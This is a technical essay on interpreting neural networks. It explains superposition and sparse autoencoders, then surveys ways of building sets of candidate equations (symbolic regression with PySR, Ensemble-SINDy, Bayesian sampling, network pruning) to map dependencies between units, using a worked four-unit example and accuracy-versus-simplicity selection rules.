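# Describing dependencies inside neural networks with sets of candidate models

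## Units, dependencies and the case for more than one equation

An artificial neural network takes numbers that represent an image or a text and passes them through layers of units, which do simple arithmetic, to produce a prediction. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the predictions are good. It doesn't record what each unit is for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One approach is to pick a unit and look for an equation that predicts its value from the values of other units.

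Several equations can usually describe a dependency adequately. A formula with two terms may predict nearly as well as one with nine, and two formulas of the same length may be about equally accurate without sharing any terms. Some methods therefore keep a set of candidate equations, from the simplest to the most accurate, and summarise which elements appear in them. The concern behind these methods comes from statistics, where Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect. Allgaier, Banaschewski and colleagues (2015), in *Nonlinear functional mapping of the human brain*, summarised such a set for brain imaging data by searching for equations that link brain regions and counting which regions appeared in them.

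### Neurons, features and superposition

The basic computing element is the neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. A layer of 512 neurons gives 512 activations for each input, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space.

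Many neurons are active on unrelated inputs. This makes them hard to interpret, though they would otherwise be the obvious units to write equations about. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An equation that includes the second neuron may predict very well without showing which of the four kinds of text matters.

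Researchers therefore often work with features, patterns that the network represents and that may be spread over several neurons. The term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property a human could understand, but preferred to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. In practice, they rely on a geometric picture in which each feature is a direction in activation space and a layer's activations are a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

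A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Different colours can then share the same point. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, is at (1/3, 0). So is a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue partly cancel the red. If at most two of red, green and blue are present at once, no two colours share a point, but this restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

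Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned it when trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

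### Sparse autoencoders as a source of units

If features are hidden in this way, someone has to dig them out. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the recorded activations of one layer. It rewrites the layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f1(x) d1 + f2(x) d2 + …

where d1, d2 and so on are the directions of the features, f1(x), f2(x) and so on are their activations on this input, nearly all of them zero, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the feature activations and a decoder adds the directions back up. The standard training objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature activation. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a heavy penalty throws information away, while a light one leaves so many features active at once that the result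 is hard to read. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Later work scaled the method up. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature that the survey describes as "sycophantic praise" activates strongly on phrases like "a generous and gracious man".

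From here on, a unit is any internal variable whose value can be recorded: a neuron, a direction in a layer, or a learned feature. Learned features make the most readable equations, but they are less reliable than they look because they depend partly on the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of two runs as well as they could, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 would mean identical directions). In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were. Many of the features that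 only one run found were still interpretable.

The amount of training data matters too, but its effect barely shows in the usual quality score, reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). In one configuration, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million.

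The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which somebody has to choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe how a small dictionary might have six features for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". The larger one is sparser, since it needs one active feature instead of two, but it no longer has separate features for colour and shape. They also decomposed a real feature for "Einstein" into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Smaller dictionaries, however, miss some information altogether.

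The true features of real networks are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on synthetic features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, some active often and most of them rarely. Three of the four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the directions while accounting for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered the most, at 43%. The recovered features were almost all frequent ones. Real features are probably not arranged at random, so I would not apply these percentages to real models, but rare features look fragile there too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that some features in TopK autoencoders that look interpretable stop activating when a text is paraphrased, and that most of these features are rare.

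The failures in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* are concentrated among features whose activation is close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording pushes them out of the top k.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of activations, but not a complete list of what the network uses. The results of fitting equations to a dictionary's units therefore hold for that particular dictionary. A unit that matters may also be missing from the recordings, and a closely correlated unit can then take its place in the equation.

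### Three meanings of "depends on"

Suppose someone has chosen a set of units and reports that unit A depends on unit B. This could be a structural claim that a path of weights runs from B to A, or a predictive claim that B's activation helps to predict A's. It could also be a causal claim that A changes if someone sets B to a different value and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

An invented example, small enough to check on paper, keeps these apart. Four units in a first layer have the activations h1, h2, h3 and h4. A unit in the second layer has the activation

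g = h1 + 0.5 h2 − 0.1 h4 + c

where the constant c is large enough that the sum never falls below zero. The unit is therefore always in its active range, its ReLU changes nothing, and the equation is exact. Units h1, h2 and h4 vary independently of one another, each with variance 1. Unit h3 also has variance 1 and is independent of h2 and h4, but its correlation with h1 is 0.98. It has no weight into g. One can picture h1 as active on French text and h3 as active on French accents.

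| Unit | Weight into g | Share of g's variance the unit predicts alone | Change in g when the unit goes up by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 1 | 79% | +1 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 20% | +0.5 |
| h3 | none | 76% | 0 |
| h4 | −0.1 | 0.8% | −0.1 |

Unit h3 predicts g almost as well as h1 does, yet it has no connection to g and no effect on it. Unit h4 has a connection weight to g and affects it, but is nearly useless as a predictor.

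Structure and effect agree in this table only because the example is simple. If g's weighted sum were far below zero, the ReLU would output zero, and a small change in h1 would not affect that output, whatever the weight. In a deeper network, the effects along two paths from B to A can also cancel. A path of weights therefore makes an effect possible, but whether the effect occurs can depend on the input.

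The brain study by Allgaier and colleagues was only about prediction. They had recordings of people lying in a scanner with no task, and they used "dependence" to mean that one region's signal appears in equations that predict another's. Researchers can go beyond prediction with a neural network because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

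### Why one best equation misleads

Breiman argued that a conclusion drawn from a fitted model is about the model's mechanism, which may or may not be nature's. This problem is greater when more than one model fits well. He observed that a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident.

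Breiman's simplest case is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three possible equations, in which only one variable, x8, appears more than once. If an analyst reports only the best equation, another with nearly the same error could give an almost entirely different list of important variables.

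The effect also occurs outside regression. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, from different random starting weights, and counted 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He quotes the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder, who had warned in 1989 that data often support several models almost equally.

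In the four-unit example, the best linear fits are these (constants left out):

| Units used | Best linear fit to g | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | h1 | 0.26 |
| h3 | 0.98 h3 | 0.30 |
| h1, h2 | h1 + 0.5 h2 | 0.01 |
| h3, h2 | 0.98 h3 + 0.5 h2 | 0.0496 |
| h1, h2, h4 | h1 + 0.5 h2 − 0.1 h4 | 0 |

Each fit's error is the sum of the variances it leaves out. Using h1 alone leaves out the contributions of h2 (variance 0.25) and h4 (variance 0.01). Using h3 alone leaves out both of these and the part of h1 that h3 does not explain (variance 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396), for a total of 0.2996.

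When the equation can use only one unit, h1 beats h3 by 0.04. Someone who keeps only the best equation won't see how close h3 came, and with a few dozen recorded inputs, chance could put h3 ahead. If h1 is missing from the recordings, as a feature can be missing from a dictionary, the best two-unit equation uses h3 and h2. Most people would consider that equation a success because it accounts for 96% of the variance in g, but its largest term belongs to a unit with no connection to g.

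Ties of this sort may be less common inside networks than in Breiman's data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the effect to noise in the outcomes and remarks that it may not exist to the same extent in problems without noise. A network's unit normally has no noise, because the same input gives the same activation, so in the example the exact equation beats all the others. But a short equation leaves units out, and their contributions then act like noise, as those of h2 and h4 do when an equation uses only h1. If units are also correlated, equations that use different units can fit almost equally well. How often such near-ties occur in a given network has to be measured.

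The weights already contain the equation for g, so nobody needs to search for it. But a neuron in a large language model can have thousands of incoming weights, and its exact equation is too long for a reader to learn much from. Two learned features several layers apart are usually connected by a great many paths with non-linear steps, rather than by a single weight that can be looked up. A short equation for how one depends on the other is an approximation, and there are many ways to approximate it.

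### The procedure

The full procedure has five steps. The first four follow the order that Allgaier and colleagues used on brain data.

1. Record. Run the network on many inputs and store the activation of every unit of interest. For the example this gives a table with five columns, h1 to h4 and g, and one row per input.
2. Search. Take one unit as the target and look for formulas that predict it from the others. Symbolic regression does this by varying the form of the equation as well as its coefficients. Allgaier and colleagues ran such a search for each of 52 brain regions in each of 242 people, with the other 51 regions as possible terms.
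3. Trade off. Give each formula a score for error and a score for complexity, and keep those that no other formula beats. Applied strictly to the five fits above, this rule drops both equations with h3, since h1 does the same job at the same length with less error. A rule that also admits near-ties can keep them.
4. Summarise. Work out how much each unit matters across the surviving equations, for instance by counting appearances, and collect the results for all targets in a dependency map, a table or graph of how strongly each unit is said to depend on each other unit.
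5. Test. Set a unit's activation by hand in the network itself and see whether the target moves as the map would lead one to expect. Raising h3 leaves g exactly where it was, however often h3 appeared in the equations.

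## Searching for candidate equations for one unit

Before a search can start, the researcher picks one column of the activation table as the target and decides which other columns the equations may use.

If someone follows Allgaier and colleagues in allowing all the others, and takes h1 as the target in the four-unit example, the search can find

h1 = g − 0.5 h2 + 0.1 h4 − c

which is exact but runs backwards, because the network computes g from h1. Allowing only units from earlier layers rules this equation out. It also rules out equations between h1 and h3, which predict each other well but sit in the same layer and have no connection. The restriction makes sense when the aim is to describe how the network arrives at a value. It doesn't help if a relevant unit is missing from the table. Prokop and Gelens (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, point out that regression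 methods cannot establish on their own whether the data include every relevant variable.

### Genetic programming

The usual way to carry out symbolic regression is genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of equations and favours those with low error. A current open-source program for this is PySR, which Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes in detail. With the default settings in PySR's *API Reference*, a search for equations for g goes roughly like this:

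1. The program represents each equation as a tree. For h1 + 0.5 h2, the plus sign is at the top. One branch holds h1, and the other holds a multiplication sign with 0.5 and h2 below it. The tree has five nodes, and PySR uses this count as the complexity unless the user chooses another measure.
2. It fills 31 separate populations with 27 equations each. They are random and tiny, for example 3.2 + h1.
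3. It draws 15 equations at random from a population and nearly always takes the most accurate as the parent, after a correction that favours sizes that are rare in the population.
4. It copies the parent and mutates the copy by adding or deleting a node, changing an operator, nudging a constant or exchanging one unit for another. In about 3% of cases it takes two parents instead and swaps a branch of one with a branch of the other.
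5. It puts the new equation in the place of the oldest one in the population.
6. After many such replacements, it simplifies the equations and adjusts their constants with a standard numerical optimiser.
7. It records the most accurate equation so far at each complexity in a list, the "hall of fame", and copies some equations from one population to another. Steps 3 to 7 then repeat, 100 times by default.

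Replacing the oldest equation rather than the worst keeps a population from settling too early on one form. The hall of fame still holds the best equations, and some of them return to the populations later.

Step 6 is needed because an equation with a good form can still have a large error if its constants are bad. If a mutation adds h2 to the one-unit equation for g with a coefficient of 2, the error rises from 0.26 to 2.26, whereas a coefficient of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.01. Simplification should not happen too often, because the search may need to go through a needlessly complicated equation to reach a useful one. In Cranmer's example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but a single mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y.

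PySR's home page, PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, has a small worked example with 100 rows and five predictors, x0 to x4. The target is x0² + 2.5382 cos(x3) − 0.5, without noise. The search returned six equations:

| Complexity | Equation (constants rounded) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.43 | 42.35 |
| 3 | x0² | 3.44 |
| 5 | x0² − 0.281 | 3.36 |
| 6 | x0² + cos(x3) | 1.37 |
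| 8 | x0² + 2.457 cos(x3) | 0.25 |
| 10 | x0² + 2.538 (cos(x3) − 0.197) | 0.00 |

The longest equation is the true formula, slightly rearranged, and none of the three irrelevant predictors appears anywhere.

PySR returns only one equation per complexity, so it leaves out equations of the same complexity that fit almost as well. In the four-unit example, it would keep h1 and drop h3. To see the alternatives, a researcher has to save them during the search or search again with h1 removed.

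Allgaier and colleagues used Eureqa, a program that goes back to work Schmidt and Lipson published in 2009. Cranmer credits it with helping to make symbolic regression practical on noisy data. Eureqa breeds new equations from the current Pareto front, which is the set of equations whose accuracy no simpler equation in the population matches. A finished search gave about 20 equations per target. Eureqa is closed-source, and Cranmer reports that it has fallen out of common use in the sciences. Allgaier and colleagues describe it as something of a black box and would prefer an open program.

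### What the operators and the size limit exclude

A search can only find equations that its operators can build. Allgaier and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which are also PySR's defaults. These operators can express products and ratios of units, which a plain linear regression would miss. They can't produce a ReLU, which is zero over a whole range and then rises, because an arithmetic formula that is zero over a whole range is zero everywhere. This causes no trouble in the four-unit example because g is always in its active range. If c were smaller and g were often zero, the search would return smooth curves that approximate the kink, and the more accurate ones would have longer equations.

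PySR lets the user add almost any function of one or two numbers as an operator, including functions with jumps. Cranmer gives the example of an astrophysical power law whose exponent changes at a threshold. For a neural network, the obvious operators to add are its own activation functions. But each extra operator enlarges the space of possible equations, so adding every operator that might be needed makes the search harder.

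The size limit restricts the results just as much. PySR's default maximum is 30 nodes. Joining n units with two-input operators takes n − 1 operators, so an equation can include at most 15 units. If each unit has its own coefficient and the equation also has a constant, the maximum is seven. Under this limit, the equation for a neuron with thousands of incoming weights will leave out most of its inputs, whatever the data contain. Physicists have needed longer equations. Bendavid, Conde and colleagues (2025) used PySR on simulated particle collisions and selected a 33-node equation for one quantity in *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression*.

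### Why repeated runs return different equations

The starting equations, the parents and the mutations are all random, so two searches take different paths through a space too large to search fully. PySR reproduces a search exactly only if the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (Roy, Dey and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to the starting point among the weaknesses of genetic programming.

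Different runs may return the same function written in different ways, such as h1 (1 + h2) and h1 + h1 h2. They may also return equations that use different units, which becomes more likely as the number of predictors grows. At PySR's default settings, about 1.2% of mutations exchange one variable for another, which is nearly 6,000 exchanges in a search with 500,000 mutations. With four predictors, the search will soon compare an equation that contains h3 with a copy that contains h1 instead. With 4,095 predictors, if the program draws the new unit at random, an exchange would bring in one particular unit only once or twice in the whole search, and probably in the wrong equation. Other mutations can also bring the unit in, but a run that finds a good substitute early may well keep it.

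Long equations seem to vary more than short ones. Bendavid and colleagues simulated a process whose known law is a constant times 1 + cos²θ, and made eight versions of the data by sorting the results into between 10 and 1,000 bins. The most accurate equation was different for each version and never had the form of the law. The equation chosen to balance accuracy and size was a constant plus a multiple of cos²θ all eight times. They varied the data rather than the random start, so this is only indirect evidence about reruns. Still, the extra terms in the most accurate equations were fitting noise from the simulation, which can be done in many different ways.

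Variation between runs can also be useful, since each run adds candidates. For maps of two individual people, Allgaier and colleagues restarted the search 100 times and pooled the equations. Within a single search, using more populations may make the equations more diverse, according to PySR's documentation, but the search takes longer.

### Resampling a fixed library of terms

A researcher who can list the possible terms in advance can generate a set of equations without genetic programming, by using ordinary regression to choose among the terms. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) does this for systems that change over time. It computes a library of terms, such as every variable, every square and every product of two variables, and fits the rate of change as a weighted sum of them. Then it sets small coefficients to zero, refits the rest, and repeats. For a unit in a network,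 the researcher can fit the target unit's activation instead of the rate of change.

*Ensemble-SINDy* (Fasel, Kutz and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method that produces many models. One version draws rows from the data table at random, with repeats, until it has as many as the original, so each sample contains about 63% of the original rows. The program fits a model to each sample and reports every term's inclusion probability, which is the share of models in which its coefficient is not zero. Another version, library bagging, keeps all the rows but gives each fit a random selection of terms.

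The two versions produce quite different results on the four-unit example. Suppose the library contains h1 to h4 and a constant, the data has many rows, and the program drops coefficients below 0.2. Library bagging draws two of the four units each time, so there are six equally likely pairs.

| Unit | Inclusion probability, resampled rows | Inclusion probability, random pairs of units |
| --- | --- | --- |
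| h1 | 100% | 50% |
| h2 | 100% | 50% |
| h3 | 0% | 33% |
| h4 | 0% | 0% |

With all four units available, every sample of rows gives the same coefficients, because a network's activations contain no noise, and the equation never includes h3. When only a random pair of units is available, the equation includes h3 whenever h1 is absent. Row resampling measures how much the choice of terms depends on limited data.

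*How Low Can You Go?* (2026) uses Ensemble-SINDy to decide what data to collect next, and also computes the variance of each coefficient across the fits. *Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* (2023) proves that the method converges exponentially to the correct terms. This is useful for finding a single law, but it means that row resampling gradually stops producing alternatives as the recordings grow. Library bagging keeps producing them, but it gives h3 some credit even though h3 has no connection to the unit.

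Fasel and colleagues report that Ensemble-SINDy produces a model and its statistics in seconds, while a Bayesian alternative takes several hours. The weak point of Ensemble-SINDy is its library of candidate terms, because no model can include a term that isn't in the library. Fasel and colleagues call the choice of library crucial. With one target and 4,095 predictors, including all products of two different predictors would add about 8.4 million terms.

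### Sampling equations by their probability

Bayesian methods give every equation a probability:

p(equation | data) ∝ p(data | equation) × p(equation)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the equation given the data. The last factor is the prior, its probability before the data. Nobody can compute the posterior for all possible equations, so programs sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, describes this method as repeated sampling in which each sample depends only on the one before.

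The Bayesian Machine Scientist, by Guimerà and colleagues, searches by proposing changes to an equation and accepting or rejecting each one. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) gives examples of these changes. The program may propose changing θ × x1, where θ is a constant, to θ + x1 (another operator), θ × x1 + x2 (an added term) or θ × exp(x2) (a replaced block). It scores each equation by its description length, which is shorter for equations that are more probable given the data. It always accepts a proposal with a shorter description and sometimes accepts one with a longer description. If the description grows by 2, the chance of acceptance is e⁻², or about 14%.

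After enough steps, the chain visits each equation in proportion to its posterior probability. If h3 is in 30% of the equations in a well-run Bayesian sample, that figure is an estimate of the probability that h3 belongs in the equation, given the prior. Genetic programming doesn't sample equations in this way, so the percentage of PySR's final equations that contain h3 depends on the tournament size and the mutation rates as well as on the data.

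The method depends heavily on the prior, though. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), Guimerà and colleagues derived theirs from the operators in 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. There is no particular reason to expect a language model's features to combine in the same way. A user can choose a flat prior instead.

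Users often keep only one equation from the sample. For its comparisons, *VaSST* (2026) ran the Bayesian Machine Scientist for 2,000 rounds and kept only the formula with the shortest description. It also ran the method from *Bayesian Symbolic Regression* (2019), which samples sums of several trees, and kept only the last sum. Roy and colleagues object to this practice, and their method reports several equations with high posterior support. They tested it on problems with four to eight predictors, far fewer than the thousands of units in a layer.

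### Pruning a network into equations

Another approach is to train a small network whose neurons apply recognisable functions. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses functions such as squares, sines, exponentials and products, so the trained network can be written out as a formula. At first the formula is very long. The program removes the connections that contribute least, retrains the rest, and repeats. Each round yields a shorter equation, and Jacobson and colleagues keep all of them.

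The equations in such a family are closely related, because a connection stays at zero once the program has removed it. If the program removes the connection from h1 early and keeps the one from h3, all the later equations use h3. Getting a different family requires training again from different starting weights.

The pruning score multiplies a connection's weight by the average activation that passes through it and ignores the sign of the result. If the activation's positive and negative values cancel out, the connection would score close to zero, however much it matters. Sparse autoencoder features normally aren't negative, which avoids that problem, but a feature that is active on one input in 10,000 also has a tiny average, so the program would tend to prune rare features first.

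### What a full map costs

The search described so far is for one target, but a dependency map needs a search for each unit. Allgaier and colleagues used 12 core-hours per brain region, where a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. The table applies that figure to networks.

| Targets | Search per target | Core-hours | Core-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 brain regions, one person | 12 core-hours | 624 | 0.07 |
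| 4,096 units | 12 core-hours | 49,152 | 5.6 |
| 4,096 units | 100 restarts of 1 core-hour | 409,600 | 47 |
| 131,000 units | 12 core-hours | 1,572,000 | 179 |

The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied has 4,096 units, and the one that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B has 131,000. With 500 cores, the search in the second row would take about four days, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The search in the last row would take four and a half months.

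Twelve core-hours was the computing time allotted to an early version of Eureqa, and nobody has shown that it is the right amount for a network's units. Faster software would reduce the time needed, but Allgaier and colleagues warn that each search takes longer to find anything meaningful when there are more predictors. Going from 51 predictors to 4,095 raises the number of possible pairs from 1,275 to about 8.4 million. Cranmer's own comparison of programs does not list PySR as handling high-dimensional data.

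More rows also make the search slower. A six-minute scan with one image every two seconds has 180 rows, while a language model can supply millions. To save time on large tables, PySR compares equations on small batches of at most 512 rows by default. If the target is a feature that is active on one row in 10,000, about 95% of these batches contain no active row, and the equation "always zero" fits them perfectly. The researcher would have to use larger batches or collect extra rows where the feature is active, though those extra rows would change the data that the equations describe.

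### Reducing the number of predictors

The remedy that takes the least computation is to discard most of the predictors before the search. Allgaier and colleagues propose running FFX (Fast Function Extraction) first and genetic programming afterwards. FFX, which has no random element, builds models from terms of prescribed kinds, such as products of two signals, checks at each stage how much they explain, and drops the variables that seem to explain little. Allgaier and colleagues expect this to reduce computing time hugely but narrow the search. PySR has a simpler option, which ranks the predictors with random forests (collections of decision trees) and keeps only as many of the top-ranked ones as the user asks for.

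Which units are lost depends on how the screen ranks them. A screen that keeps the two units that each predict g best on their own would keep h1 and h3 and discard h2. But h3 adds nothing once h1 is in the equation, while h2 would remove nearly all of the remaining error. A screen that dropped h3 as a near-copy of h1 would avoid this mistake, but it would also remove the main alternative that a set of candidate equations is supposed to reveal. Ranking units individually can also discard those that matter only in combination. If a target is the product of two independent units that both average zero, neither unit is correlated with the target.

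Principal component analysis replaces the units with a few weighted sums of them, chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, applied it to a network trained to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles, came from a quark or a gluon. The network summarises each jet in 64 numbers. A new classifier given only the first five components did as well as the full network, with an AUC of 0.902 (the chance that it ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet). Five predictors are few enough for symbolic regression to handle easily.

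But an equation in components is no longer an equation in units, because each component is a mixture of the original 64 numbers. The first component that Vent and colleagues found correlates with both the number of particles in a jet and the variety of particle types. In the four-unit example, the first component is an equally weighted sum of h1 and h3. It accounts for 99% of the variance in h1, so an equation that uses it predicts g very well. The analysis would discard the difference between h1 and h3 first because it has so little variance, but that difference is the only information in the recordings that could show which of the two units is connected to g.

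## Trading accuracy against simplicity

Any of these searches leaves the researcher with equations of different lengths, and the longer ones are usually more accurate. To state exactly which of them belong on the Pareto front, let E(f) be the error of an equation f and C(f) its complexity. Equation f dominates equation f′ if

E(f) ≤ E(f′) and C(f) ≤ C(f′), with at least one of the two strictly smaller.

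The Pareto front is the set of equations that no other equation dominates.

In the four-unit example, if we measure complexity by the number of units, the front has four members: a constant alone (error 1.26, the whole variance of g), h1 (0.26), h1 with h2 (0.01), and the exact equation with h1, h2 and h4.

A program can compare only the equations it has tried, so the front it reports may be missing some. It may also leave out a good equation because it chose the constants badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, refitted equations that several search programs had discarded. Nearly a quarter of them, and in extreme cases nearly two thirds, were more accurate than the equation the program had kept. The problem arises with constants inside functions such as sines and exponentials, where the fitting can get stuck far from the best value. Coefficients in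 a weighted sum don't have this problem, so a front made of sums like the ones for g is more trustworthy than one made of sines.

### Measuring complexity

The front also depends on how the researcher measures complexity. The most common measure, node count, gives every node a complexity of 1, but PySR lets the user set different values for constants and for each operator and variable. Someone working on a network could assign a higher complexity to a neuron that is active on several unrelated kinds of text than to a feature that is easy to interpret.

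Counting the units in an equation measures how many things a reader has to understand, but ignores how the equation combines them. Nesting, or how deeply functions sit inside one another, captures some of what node count misses. The expressions sin(sin(h1)) and h1 + h2 both have three nodes, but most people would find the sum much easier to picture. PySR can limit the depth of an equation or forbid particular nestings. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the equation down, including the digits of its constants, so a coefficient of 0.5 takes fewer bits than one of 0.4837.

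Even for a single function, the result depends on how someone writes it. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh, 2026) gives the example of 2 sin(x) cos(y), which equals sin(x + y) + sin(x − y) for all x and y. The table adds an approximation that works well when x and y are close, because the sine of a small number is nearly the number itself.

| Equation | Error | Nodes | Cost if each multiplication counts as 3 |
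| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 sin(x) cos(y) | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| sin(x + y) + x − y | small | 8 | 8 |
| sin(x + y) + sin(x − y) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

By node count, the product dominates both the sum and the approximation. If each multiplication counts as 3, the sum and the approximation are on the Pareto front and the product is not. If a search counts nodes but finds the sum and not the product, the approximation stays on the front even though a shorter exact formula exists. Chu and colleagues avoid some of these cases by simplifying equations with a computer algebra program before counting nodes. PySR's own simplification applies only a few simple rules.

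In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) object to size limits more generally, because such limits are not based on how people understand a formula. They suggest building equations from parts that a reader can understand separately. Any function of one variable is acceptable, since it can be plotted, but an operator may join two parts only if they share no variables. This rule allows h1 (1 + h2) but not h1 + h1 h2, though they are the same function and both have five nodes. Even so, 86 of the 100 equations in a well-known physics collection can be written in a form that satisfies the rule.

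A low node count does not guarantee that a formula is interpretable. *DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a 34-node formula for body fat as interpretable, but one of its terms is the sine of the sum of 738.74 times the neck circumference and another sine. A one-millimetre change in the neck measurement takes the outer sine through almost twelve full cycles, so it is hard to see what a doctor could learn from that term.

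### Rules for choosing one equation

Many users want a single equation, and several rules will pick one from the front. PySR arranges the equations by complexity and gives each one a score by comparing it with the one before:

score = (ln E(previous) − ln E(this)) / (C(this) − C(previous))

PySR scores each equation by the fall in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. Its "score" option selects the equation with the highest score. The default option, "best", selects the highest-scoring equation among those whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest. The "accuracy" option selects the equation with the lowest error.

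Two older criteria from statistics charge for each fitted constant. For n recorded inputs and k constants, and assuming roughly bell-shaped errors, they are

AIC = n ln E + 2k

BIC = n ln E + k ln n

and the equation with the lowest value wins. AIC stands for Akaike information criterion and BIC for Bayesian information criterion. For the four-unit example with 100 recorded inputs, counting one constant per unit, the values are:

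| Units | Error | PySR's score | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1.26 | none | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| h1 | 0.26 | 1.58 | −132.7 | −130.1 |
| h1, h2 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −456.5 | −451.3 |
| h1, h2, h4 | 0 | infinite | −infinity | −infinity |

All these rules pick the exact equation. The "best" option can't pick any other, since 1.5 times an error of zero is still zero. On a real computer, rounding would leave a tiny error, but the choice would be the same.

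If h4 is missing from the recordings, the last equation on the front uses h1 and h2, and its score of 3.26 is about twice the 1.58 for h1 alone. This lead almost disappears if complexity is measured by node count. The equations then have 1, 3 and 7 nodes, including the added constant, and the scores are 0.79 for h1 and 0.81 for h1 with h2.

Minimum description length favors the equation that compresses the data most. The total length is the number of bits for the equation plus the number of bits for the errors left after using it to reconstruct the data. Suppose the table stores activations to three decimal places. The errors of the equation with h1 and h2 have a standard deviation of 0.1, so they take about 8.7 bits per recorded input. If the term −0.1 h4 takes 50 bits to write down, including it shortens the total once there are at least six inputs.

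Computing the length of an equation is awkward when the equation is stored as a pruned network, so Jacobson and colleagues use a rough substitute:

S = (n/2) ln E + λw

where w is the number of remaining connections and λ is a penalty that they typically set between 0.25 and 1. If each connection counts as one constant, λ = 1 gives exactly half the AIC and therefore the same ranking. BIC corresponds to λ = ½ ln n, which is 2.3 for 100 inputs and 6.9 for a million. The range that Jacobson and colleagues use is thus fairly lenient towards long equations.

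The rule in DeepPySR, exponential Pareto selection, works differently because it doesn't use the logarithm of the error. It uses R², the share of the target's variance that the equation explains:

score = max(0.0001, R²)^ρ × exp(−λ(C − 1))

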